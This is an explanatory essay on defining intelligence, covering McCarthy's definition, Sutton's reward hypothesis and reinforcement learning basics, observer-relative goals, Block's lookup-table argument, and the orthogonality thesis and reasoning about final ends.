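# Intelligence as the computational ability to achieve goals, from McCarthy to "Reward is enough"

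## Agents, rewards and goals in reinforcement learning

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition depends on what a goal is. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, took his account of goals from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning he helped to found. On this account, having a goal means trying to maximize the total, over time, of a number called the reward. In 2021, "Reward is enough", a paper by Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Researchers still disagree about whether this hypothesis is true, false, or true only because of how its terms are defined. Following the dispute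 requires a little of the formalism of reinforcement learning.

### The agent and its environment

In this formalism, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies while the robot is searching, a person has to rescue it and the reward is −3, so when the battery is low, the robot has to weigh the cans it might find against the risk of a rescue.

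The same scheme applies to many kinds of problem. Time steps can vary in length, and an action can be a voltage sent to a motor or a decision to go to graduate school. Observations can be arbitrarily complex, but the reward is always a single number.

In reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. The reward is therefore outside the agent too, even when it is computed inside an animal's own head, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still be unable to get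 it, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it. Readers who take "external reward" to mean only a reward from a trainer will misread much of the later debate, because the term also covers signals of hunger or curiosity that a brain generates for itself.

The line between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, muscle twitches, or choices of destination. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, pointed out that this choice affects the theory. If an engineer counts a preprocessing step as part of the agent instead of the environment, the problem stays the same, but central quantities of the theory change and the same analysis can yield different performance guarantees. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field,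 includes more in the agent than Sutton and Barto do. In his diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The same machine can be described either way, but the agent receives its reward from the environment only in Sutton and Barto's description.

### Histories, policies and returns

A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adopts the most general treatment, in which the policy may depend on the entire history. Most of the theory instead uses a state, which is a summary of the history that keeps everything that matters for what happens next. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a set of course notes, gives the example of Atari video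 games, where the state consists of the last four screens because a single screen does not show how anything is moving. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the latest step, or on the current state and action.

The agent's aim is to maximize the return, which is the accumulated reward and usually gives later rewards less weight. With rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

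where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The return is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Had the 1 arrived a step later, the return would have been 0.729. Since the outcome is often a matter of chance, what the agent maximizes is the expected return, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting also affects which behavior is best. In an exercise from the same textbook chapter, an agent repeatedly returns to one choice. Going left brings a reward of 1 and then 0, while going right brings 0 and then 2. Going right is better when γ is 0.9, going left is better when γ is 0, and the two tie when γ is 0.5. The discount rate is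 therefore part of the agent's goal, so two agents with identical rewards can have different goals.

Some tasks end by themselves, like a game of chess or a run through a maze, and there one can simply add up the rewards without a discount. This needs care. If a maze pays 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, an agent that wanders for a thousand steps before it gets out has the same undiscounted return as one that walks straight to the exit, so the rewards contain no reason to hurry. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside supplies one. Add 2 to each of those rewards, however, and the best policy is never to leave. (In an endless discounted task, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to which policy is best.)

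A third option, for tasks without an end, is to maximize the average reward per step, which gives the distant future as much weight as the present. Bowling and colleagues cover all these forms with one formula in which the discount can depend on what has just happened. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 throughout gives total or average reward, and a discount that sometimes drops to 0 divides the stream into episodes.

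### Reward and value

A value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a certain policy from there on. Reward covers only the present step, so a state's value can differ from the reward received there. Sutton and Barto show this on a grid of 25 squares, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of −1 for trying to step off the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent to a square away from the edge. If the agent moves at random, the value of A is 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent is then likely to bump into the edge. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back to A each time and collects 10 every five steps, which raises the value of A to 24.4 even though the rewards are unchanged.

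Sutton illustrated the distinction with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in a conversation with the cognitive scientist Stephen José Hanson, reproduced in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He explained that learning changes such a program's intuitive sense of whether it is winning (the value function) and of which move to make (the policy).

Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, offers pleasure and pain as an analogy for reward. Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas were more careful at a 2023 conference session in Toronto. According to Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, they treated pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward and value, which can diverge from the reward itself. The example is an athlete who puts up with painful training to succeed later. It is not a very good example, since the distinction between reward and value already covers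 low reward now followed by high reward later. The general caution still seems right, because nothing in the formalism implies that a reward feels like anything.

### Learning by trial and error

An agent can learn a good policy without being told how its environment works. The simplest method is to keep an average of the returns that followed each action in each state, and to prefer the actions with higher averages. Given enough visits, these averages converge on the true values for the policy the agent is following. Problems of any substantial size have far too many states for a table of these averages, so practical systems use approximations that carry over from one state to similar ones.

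This kind of learning is difficult for two reasons. First, a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, as in chess, where a decisive move can come an hour before the win. Second, an agent learns nothing about actions it never takes, so it must sometimes pass up an action that has worked well in order to test another. Researchers call this second problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

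Supervised learning, the kind behind most image classifiers, avoids the second difficulty. The learner gets examples with the correct answer attached and has to extend the pattern to new cases. A reward contains much less information, because it measures how well the chosen action turned out but not whether another action would have done better. Bochman reports a version of the fish proverb by Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, in which programming gives a man a fish, supervised learning teaches him to fish, and reinforcement learning gives him a need for fish and leaves the rest to him.

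Large language models begin on or near the supervised side of this divide, because they are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. Sutton does not think this prediction counts as having a goal. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), he argued that a system that only predicts incoming tokens has no influence on them. Patel answered that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems surely has the goal of getting them right, and Sutton allowed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. One model can go through both kinds of training, and Murphy has a chapter on language models and reinforcement learning. Patel's reply therefore counts against sorting machines neatly into imitators and goal-seekers, but not against the distinction between the two kinds of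 training.

### The reward hypothesis and the argument from McCarthy

In 2004, Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...", where a scalar is a single number. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, credits the wording to Sutton in 2004 and to a 2017 lecture by Littman.

Examples make the reward hypothesis plausible. Researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, and for chess the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But the hypothesis covers *all* goals, so on a strict reading a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. Its wording, that goals can be "well thought of" as maximizing reward, is looser. Bowling and colleagues make it precise by treating a goal as a ranking of possible histories and asking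 whether there is always a reward and discount that rank policies in the same order as the goal does. Read this way, the hypothesis can be proved or disproved mathematically.

McCarthy defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and the reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing expected cumulative reward. Together they imply that a system with a general ability to learn to maximize reward would be able to achieve goals in general, and so would be intelligent. Bowling and colleagues write that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. They add, more tentatively, that it may also be necessary, since any system that could achieve every goal would at least implicitly be maximizing some reward. Sutton told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that whatever has a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent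 "almost by definition".

How strong this conclusion is depends on what "solving reinforcement learning" means. The sensible reading is one of degree. Sutton himself treats the ability to achieve goals as something that can be greater or smaller, and cats, for example, have a good deal of it. Solving the problem can't require finding the best possible policy every time. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that an exact solution would take the fastest computers thousands of years. It doesn't require a particular algorithm either. In the *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto separate the problem of reinforcement learning from the methods for it, and they count any method well suited to the problem as a reinforcement learning method. An agent may therefore plan ahead, build a model of its world or use supervised learning.

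The argument also doesn't show that anyone can write down a suitable reward for every goal in practice, even if one exists. If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. In the lecture that Bochman summarizes, Littman takes the view that the hypothesis leaves two jobs, which are designing algorithms that maximize reward and working out which rewards they should maximize. Solving reinforcement learning in the argument's sense completes only the first job.

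McCarthy's definition and the reward hypothesis need separate evidence, because either could fail without the other. No experiment can directly refute McCarthy's definition, but it could still be a poor one. Someone might grant that rewards can express every goal and still hold that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having, which McCarthy's wording does not obviously cover. Littman's list of objections to the reward hypothesis includes risk aversion, which a simple sum of rewards may not capture, and the observation that single-minded pursuit of one goal is not characteristic of good people. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and proposes to relax it, so that reward-maximizing agents become one special case in a wider science of agents. One could accept this proposal and still keep McCarthy's definition.

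## McCarthy's definition and Sutton's account of what a goal is

McCarthy wrote in a one-page memo, *Defining intelligence* (1983), that trying to define intelligence was "not very fruitful" for AI, because the field needs to identify a collection of intellectual mechanisms and analyze each one separately. His examples were tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience, communication, logical inference and non-monotonic inference, in which a reasoner may later withdraw a conclusion. For example, someone who hears about a bird infers that it can fly, then drops the inference on learning that it is a penguin. Programs of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and McCarthy expected researchers to discover others.

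McCarthy then attempted a definition anyway, and left readers to decide whether it counted as one. On his account, an intelligent entity is "good at" "understanding" its circumstances, whether it "observes" them or "is told" about them. It is also "good at" deciding what to do, assuming it "has" "goals". The quotation marks are McCarthy's, and he put them around every term he was leaving undefined, including both "has" and "goals". These terms explain one another, and only the whole set connects with behavior, so no single behavioral test can settle whether something is intelligent. McCarthy didn't find this odd, since physicists don't define a charmed quark by a measuring procedure either.

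McCarthy's sentence about "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" comes from a set of questions and answers for lay readers, which researchers usually cite as a 1998 text. In the revised version, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. Some people quote the sentence as a finished definition, but McCarthy did not present it as one. The next question is whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence. His answer begins "Not yet", and he explains that nobody can say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent.

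McCarthy's famous later sentence mentions only achieving goals, whereas half of his attempt in the 1983 memo concerned understanding. Successful action can demonstrate understanding, but understanding, he wrote, "isn't identical with it".

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

People achieve goals through strength, wealth and luck as well as thinking, and "the computational part" excludes the first three. In reinforcement learning terms, the phrase roughly means the agent, since muscles and bank accounts belong to the environment. It is less clear whether speed and memory count. A chess program will win more games on a faster computer, and by a plain reading of the definition it is then more intelligent. But McCarthy thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them", which suggests that he cared much more about the program than the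 amount of computing.

The word "part" raises another difficulty, because it implies that the contribution of computation can be separated from everything else. Suppose two control programs, A and B, each run in a weak robot body and in a strong one, and the robots try to carry boxes up a flight of stairs. The table gives the share of attempts that succeed, with two possibilities for how well B does.

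| | Weak body | Strong body |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20% | 40% |
| Program B, first possibility | 60% | 80% |
| Program B, second possibility | 30% | 90% |

If the first possibility holds, replacing A with B adds 40 percentage points in either body, and replacing the weak body with the strong one adds 20 points under either program. The two contributions add up, so it makes sense to speak of the program's share. If the second possibility holds, B adds 10 points in the weak body and 50 in the strong one, perhaps because B plans movements that only a strong arm can carry out. Going from A in the weak body to B in the strong body then gains 70 points in total, but the program's share is 10 points if the engineer changes the program first and 50 if she changes the body first. Averaging the two gives the program 30 points, but that average depends on which bodies were tested.

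Even in the tidy case, B's advantage is the same in both bodies only when measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, B triples the success rate in the weak body and doubles it in the strong one. So McCarthy's phrase does not, in general, identify a quantity. It can still support a ranking when one program does better in both bodies, as B does under either possibility. But if B had scored 10 percent in the weak body and 90 in the strong one, neither program would have been better in both. A natural solution is to compare programs in the same body, or over an agreed range of bodies. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes a general form of the second approach, averaging an agent's performance over many environments.

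"Ability" refers to what a system would do over a range of occasions. A lottery winner has achieved the goal of becoming rich without much ability to do so, and a chess master keeps her ability while she is asleep. Expected return captures the same idea because it averages over what might have happened. Like Sutton, McCarthy treated intelligence as a matter of degree. He rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine is intelligent, and called some programs "somewhat intelligent".

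The phrase "achieve goals" doesn't specify whose goals they are or how hard they are to reach. A thermostat achieves its one goal nearly all the time and a mathematician who works on famous open problems mostly fails, but nobody concludes that the thermostat is more intelligent. Success rates are therefore a fair way to compare systems only when the systems pursue the same goals. Like the word "assuming" in the memo, the phrase also takes the goals as given, so it leaves open whether a system can reason about which goals to have.

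McCarthy's account of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, shows why he might have wanted the words "in the world" in his definition. MYCIN did better than medical students and practicing doctors, provided that its users kept to its limits. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events that happen in time, so its users had to supply the common sense. MYCIN was very good at reaching a goal in the simplified world its designers had given it, which is a more limited ability than reaching goals in the world its patients lived in.

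### Goals in the eye of an observer

McCarthy thought the "computational" part of his definition still needed work, while Sutton thought the "goals" part did. In a note of July 2016, *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton called McCarthy's sentence one of the best definitions and pretty straightforward, except that it needs an account of what it means to have a goal and how anyone can tell whether a system really has one or only seems to.

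According to Sutton, having a goal is a relationship between a system and an observer, although people talk as if it were a property of the system. A system counts as achieving goals when an observer can understand it "more usefully" by looking at its outcomes than at its mechanisms. For Sutton, understanding a system means being able to predict and control it.

Sutton's main example is a thermostat. A homeowner who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of her living room tomorrow evening without knowing the weather or how the device works. She finds it useful to describe the thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees, so for her it has that goal. A repairer who has to find out why the room is cold needs to know that a strip of metal bends as the air cools and tips a drop of mercury, which switches on the furnace. For the repairer, the thermostat has no goal. Sutton treats a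 chess computer in the same way. A weak player does best to assume that it is trying to checkmate him. Its programmer, who knows that it looks only, say, four moves ahead, can predict it better from the mechanism and beat it with a trap that takes five moves. Sutton repeats the thermostat argument in a journal commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), which ends with the same account of a goal-achieving system.

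Sutton acknowledges a debt to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of looking at things the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett distinguished this from the physical stance, in which people predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which they predict that a thing will do what its maker built it to do. Sutton reduces these stances to a contrast between outcomes and mechanisms, but the design stance doesn't fit neatly on either side. For example, the owner of an alarm clock predicts that it will ring at seven because its purpose is to ring at the set time. The owner is predicting from an outcome, yet few people would say the clock has a goal.

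Simpler objects cause more trouble for Sutton's test. A marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom, and anyone who wants to find it should use that fact and ignore how it rolls. Taken literally, the test makes the marble a goal-achieving system. Sutton could reply that the marble has almost no intelligence because it does no computing. He gave a better answer in *Mind Is About Information* (2001), where he called the thermostat "slightly mindlike" and located purpose in "the varying of means to achieve fixed ends". He took this idea from the psychologist William James, whom the 2016 note doesn't mention. James compared an air bubble with a frog, both rising through water until an inverted jar blocks them. The bubble stays trapped, but the frog keeps trying until it finds a way around. By this test the marble is like the bubble, because it will never climb a ridge to reach a lower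 place on the other side.

The observer's view of a goal also differs from the one used in reinforcement learning, where the reward and the discount rate fix the goal whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the system as having one. A badly trained robot that receives a reward has a goal in this formal sense, though an observer may predict its stumbling more easily from its motors than from that goal. The thermostat receives no reward but has a goal from the homeowner's point of view. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson suggested that a furnace might count as a reward maximizer. Sutton answered that the two are in one way opposites, since a heating system drives an error to zero and is told what to do, whereas a reward maximizer has to work out what to do.

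Still, an observer can describe the thermostat as maximizing a reward equal to the negative of the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. The reward hypothesis seems to allow this description, since it says that goals can be "well thought of" as maximizing reward. In a list of principles that begins with the hypothesis, Sutton explains that readers may take "is" throughout to mean "is well thought of as". On that reading, an observer can use a reward to describe a system that contains no reward signal.

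### The cost of depending on an observer

If having a goal depends on the observer, and intelligence is part of the ability to achieve goals, then intelligence depends on the observer too. The novice should call the chess computer intelligent, but its programmer should not. The programmer could even make it less intelligent just by studying it. And if neuroscientists one day predict people better from their neurons than from their aims, those neuroscientists would have to say that people no longer have goals.

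Sutton accepts this. According to ITBear's *图灵奖得主萨顿：大模型缺真实体验* (2026), he said at the close of a summer school in China in July 2026 that goals, including those of human beings, are interpretations that people supply to explain outcomes. One can explain a person's behavior in terms of nerves and physiology, or by saying that the person seeks wealth or a settled life. Both descriptions are accurate, and they suit different purposes. He concluded that intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on the observer's viewpoint and purpose.

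Dennett argued that this does not make goals arbitrary. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it predicts well is an objective matter. Treating a thunderstorm as an angry agent, for example, does not help anyone forecast it. Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. He argued that they would miss something real, because many different sequences of movements would have amounted to the same order for shares, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what those sequences have in common. If Dennett is right, the homeowner's description picks out a pattern that exists whether or not a repairer has any use for it.

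This defense works better for Dennett's view than for Sutton's, because Sutton asks which description is *more* useful, and the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and task even when the pattern doesn't change. A small change to Sutton's account would be to drop the comparison and ask only whether the description by outcomes predicts well. Someone repairing a thermostat could then agree that it has a goal, even if that fact doesn't help with the repair. McCarthy's own view was closer to this. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), he argued that one may ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, and that such ascriptions are useful partly because they can help people repair or improve a machine. So he did not think that looking inside the device made the ascription pointless.

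This dependence on the observer is a limited problem for most scientific purposes, because once someone has specified a goal, how well a system achieves it does not depend on who is watching. A chess program's rating is the same for the novice and the programmer, and they can disagree only about whether winning is the program's own goal. The observer matters more when the question is what goal a system actually has, for instance when someone wants to know whether a machine will keep pursuing an aim after circumstances change.

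### Mechanisms and the lookup table

McCarthy gave mechanisms a much larger role than Sutton's account does. Asked whether intelligence is a single thing, he said no, because it "involves mechanisms", only some of which AI research had learned to reproduce. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player uses, by using enormous amounts of computation instead. He thought that competition and commerce had spoiled chess as a scientific subject, and compared this to geneticists after 1910 breeding fruit flies for races. He wrote that whenever a computer needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms the task requires.

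Sutton drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he recalled that researchers who had tried to build human understanding into chess programs were bad losers, dismissing massive search as "brute force" after it beat the world champion in 1997. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had won in chess, and also in Go, speech recognition and vision. McCarthy had predicted that AI would sooner or later overcome its "scandalous weakness" at Go. He expected the advance to come from mechanisms for dividing a position into parts, as human players do, but by Sutton's account it came from search and learning at scale. That counts against McCarthy's forecast of how to build capable programs, though it does not settle whether two programs that win equally often are equally intelligent.

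The philosopher Ned Block devised an extreme case of that question in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). In his example, a machine stores a list of every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. Whenever its human partner types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next reply from it. For an hour, it converses as well as a person does. Block held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies display belongs to the people who drew up the list. If he is right, two systems can behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, so no purely behavioral definition of intelligence can be correct.

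The argument about conversation also applies to goals. A giant table with one entry for each history can hold any policy, and a table that copies a brilliant agent's policy earns the same expected return as the agent. The table also seems to pass Sutton's 2016 test, because most observers would predict its behavior better from its outcomes than from its mechanism. The mechanism can be described in one sentence, but that description doesn't help anyone predict what the table will do next unless they also have the table.

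Many people reply that such a lookup table could not exist. If an agent can receive ten different observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations after a hundred steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that his point was about the concept of intelligence, for which a possible case is enough. Dennett was unmoved by such cases, because nothing in the real world could pass a demanding test of conversation that way. They both seem to be right, but about different questions. The size of the table shows that wide-ranging success is excellent evidence of an economical mechanism, because nothing else would fit in a skull or a computer, but it does not show that intelligence consists of success.

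Others say that the intelligence went into making the table, since somebody had to work out all the replies. That is true, but an outside origin does not by itself stop a system from being intelligent. Evolution shaped human brains, and engineers write programs. A better reply is that a lookup table cannot detect a wrong entry, let alone correct it. Sutton's *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001) insisted that "it matters how the system was made", for a practical reason. A system that depends on its designers to keep its knowledge correct cannot grow beyond what a few people can hold in their heads. Programmers had tried something like a small version of Block's machine in early chess programs, which contained advice on which moves to make in which kinds of position. The rules multiplied and interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs became brittle. The 2016 definition includes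 none of this.

One can also accept the conclusion that Block found absurd and call the table intelligent, since searching a list is a computation and McCarthy's definition doesn't require elegance. McCarthy's own writings offer support for both views. In 1956, twenty-five years before Block's paper, he and Claude Shannon described a machine that looks up its responses in a dictionary, in their preface to the collection *Automata Studies*. They thought that it would satisfy Turing's criterion for thinking but not match the ordinary concept, and they suggested that a deeper definition would have to consider how a machine arrives at its responses. In 2007, however, McCarthy wrote that any machine able to pass Turing's test certainly counts as intelligent, which would seem to cover Block's table. He still stressed mechanisms and had a low opinion of programs that make up for missing understanding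 with sheer computation. For someone who shares that opinion, the best reading of "the computational part" includes efficiency, so that a system is more intelligent if it achieves the same goals with less computation and storage. On that reading the table's intelligence is close to zero. But the definition doesn't mention efficiency, and McCarthy never worked out how to weigh it against success.

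In the AIhub conversation, Sutton rejected the label of behaviorist, saying that reinforcement learning researchers study the algorithms inside the mind. His research is therefore about internal mechanisms, even though an observer applying his test for having a goal would disregard them.

### Adapting behavior

Sutton has lately defined intelligence differently, as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behavior. Huang (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* that he gave this definition at Tsinghua University on December 3, 2026. The wording is translated back from Chinese, so his English may have differed slightly. He had used much the same definition on July 17 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Jin (2026) adds in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板* that he spoke there of continual adapting and adjusting, and quoted James on reaching fixed ends by varied means. The transcript in 新浪财经's *萨顿：现在的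 AI 还不算真智能* (2026) shows him discussing McCarthy's definition before offering his own. About a week later, at the summer school, he used McCarthy's definition again, so he apparently regards the two as compatible.

They are not equivalent, and how much they differ depends on what "adapting" means. In the weakest sense, a system adapts its behavior if it does different things in different circumstances, as a thermostat and almost any program do. In James's sense, the system must also try other means when one fails, as the frog does, though it need not remember anything afterward. In the strongest sense, the system must learn, so that experience changes how it later acts in the same situation. Sutton seems to intend this sense, since at Tsinghua he contrasted learning machines with machines that have finished learning, and put today's language models in the second group.

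Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, has long defended a definition of this kind, and Sutton wrote his 2020 commentary in response to Wang's proposal. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a system instinctive if it always solves a given problem the same way, and intelligent only if its way of solving the problem changes with experience. He therefore argues that a test of an adaptive system should check whether it would achieve its goal if the future resembled its past experience, not whether it actually does. A system can thus be intelligent and still fail because the world changes without any pattern, while an instinctive system can succeed every time.

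McCarthy's definition leads to a different conclusion about such cases. Suppose a chess program learns by playing against itself, and its makers then switch the learning off, but it still beats every human opponent. For McCarthy, it has a considerable ability to achieve at least one goal, and the computational part of that ability has not changed. If intelligence requires adapting, and adapting means learning, the program lost its intelligence when its makers switched the learning off. So would a chess master who could no longer form lasting memories but still played as well as ever, which is hard to accept. Perhaps it is more natural to say that both have lost one important component of intelligence, the ability to improve.

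Sutton thinks learning matters so much because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) summarizes it, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If that is correct, a system that stops learning will eventually do worse at reaching its goals, which makes it less intelligent by McCarthy's definition. Intelligence in a large and changing world would then require adapting, even though the definition doesn't mention it. The two definitions would give different results only where the world is small and stable enough for a fixed policy to do well indefinitely, as in chess.

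The new formula does not exclude Block's table either. Because the table has an entry for every history, it can respond to a tenth failure differently from the first, just as a learner would. Viewed from the outside, a learning program is also a rule that assigns actions to histories. The word "adapting" excludes the table only if it refers to a change inside the system, such as a change in what it has stored or in the strengths of its connections. On that reading, Sutton's definition is partly about mechanisms, which brings it closer to McCarthy's view than the 2016 note was. In another respect it is further from McCarthy's view, because it omits "the computational part". A strong robot that adapts will reach more goals than a weak robot running the same program, and the new wording does not exclude the effect of strength.

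## Whether intelligence includes reasoning about which goals to have

By McCarthy's definition, someone who is very good at achieving a foolish goal is highly intelligent. A person who solves every engineering problem in making the world's largest ball of string qualifies, even if he never asked whether the ball was worth making. Whether intelligence also includes reasoning well about which goals to have depends on the older question of whether people can reason about their ends or only about the means to them.

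### Reason in the service of given ends

David Hume thought people could reason only about means. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that people use reason to discover facts and relations between ideas, and that these discoveries move them to act only if they already have a relevant desire. Learning that a bridge is about to collapse makes a driver brake only if she wants to live. On Hume's view, a desire can be criticized indirectly when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work, but the desire itself can't be contrary to reason. Herbert Simon, who like McCarthy was a founder of AI, took the same view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he called reason "a gun for hire". He argued partly from logic, because purely factual premises never yield a conclusion about what anyone should do.

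Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, restates the position as a dilemma about learning. To learn a new goal, rather than acquire one through a blow to the head, a system has to correct its old goal against some standard. If it has such a standard, then its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, was to meet that standard all along, and the old goal was only a means. If it has no standard, the change was arbitrary and so was not learning. Either way, no system can learn a final goal.

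*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the most often cited modern statement, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some can, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

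The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people confuse the two and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the mathematician Olle Häggström, with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguished two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any given environment. The weak version holds only that nearly every pairing can exist in some environment.

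Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The orthogonality thesis is very plausible under that definition, because this skill is useful for pursuing any goal. But the thesis can't be used to show that intelligence excludes reasoning about which goals to have, because Bostrom's definition already leaves that reasoning out.

Purely instrumental reasoning gives grounds for criticizing a person's ends when they conflict, but not when they are merely trivial. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but that the man could still plan impeccably and so be very intelligent. The philosopher Sharon Street worked through what the planning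 would involve, in an example that Petersen discusses. Her character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag herself there. Her plans defeat one another, which is a failure by any standard. But Street also described a creature that feels pain on Tuesdays without minding it, and the same indifference causes that creature no trouble.

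### Cleverness, wisdom and vague ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the power to find and do whatever leads to the target one has set. It deserves praise if the target is noble, and otherwise it is mere cunning. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but also a correct view of what is worth aiming at, which Aristotle thought nobody could have without good character. McCarthy's definition of intelligence is close to this definition of cleverness, apart from the word "computational".

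Aristotle only partly supports McCarthy's critics, though, because he also wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. He gave the example of a doctor, who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) traces the argument that reason cannot alter final ends to both Aristotle and Hume.

David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975) that "what contributes to" an end includes more than means. Buying a ticket is a means to an enjoyable evening, but hearing good music may be what the evening consists of. People who want a good life, or even a good holiday, often have the means but lack a specific enough idea of what would count as one. Aurel Kolnai had already argued, in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), that choosing between means usually involves weighing ends against one another,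 because each means affects other things the person cares about. Henry Richardson developed these ideas into a full theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, people reason about an end by making it more specific, and they judge the result by how well it fits their other commitments.

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, inherit $300,000 from their father and want to divide it fairly. They begin with equal shares of $150,000. Ana then points out that she gave up $60,000 in wages to look after him. The sisters agree that they had wanted neither to end up worse off than the other because of his illness, so they decide to repay Ana first and split the remaining $240,000. That gives Ana $180,000 and Ruth $120,000. Ruth replies that Ana lived in their father's house during those years and saved $40,000 in rent. By the rule they adopted, this counts too. Ana's net loss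 was $20,000, so she should get $160,000 and Ruth $140,000.

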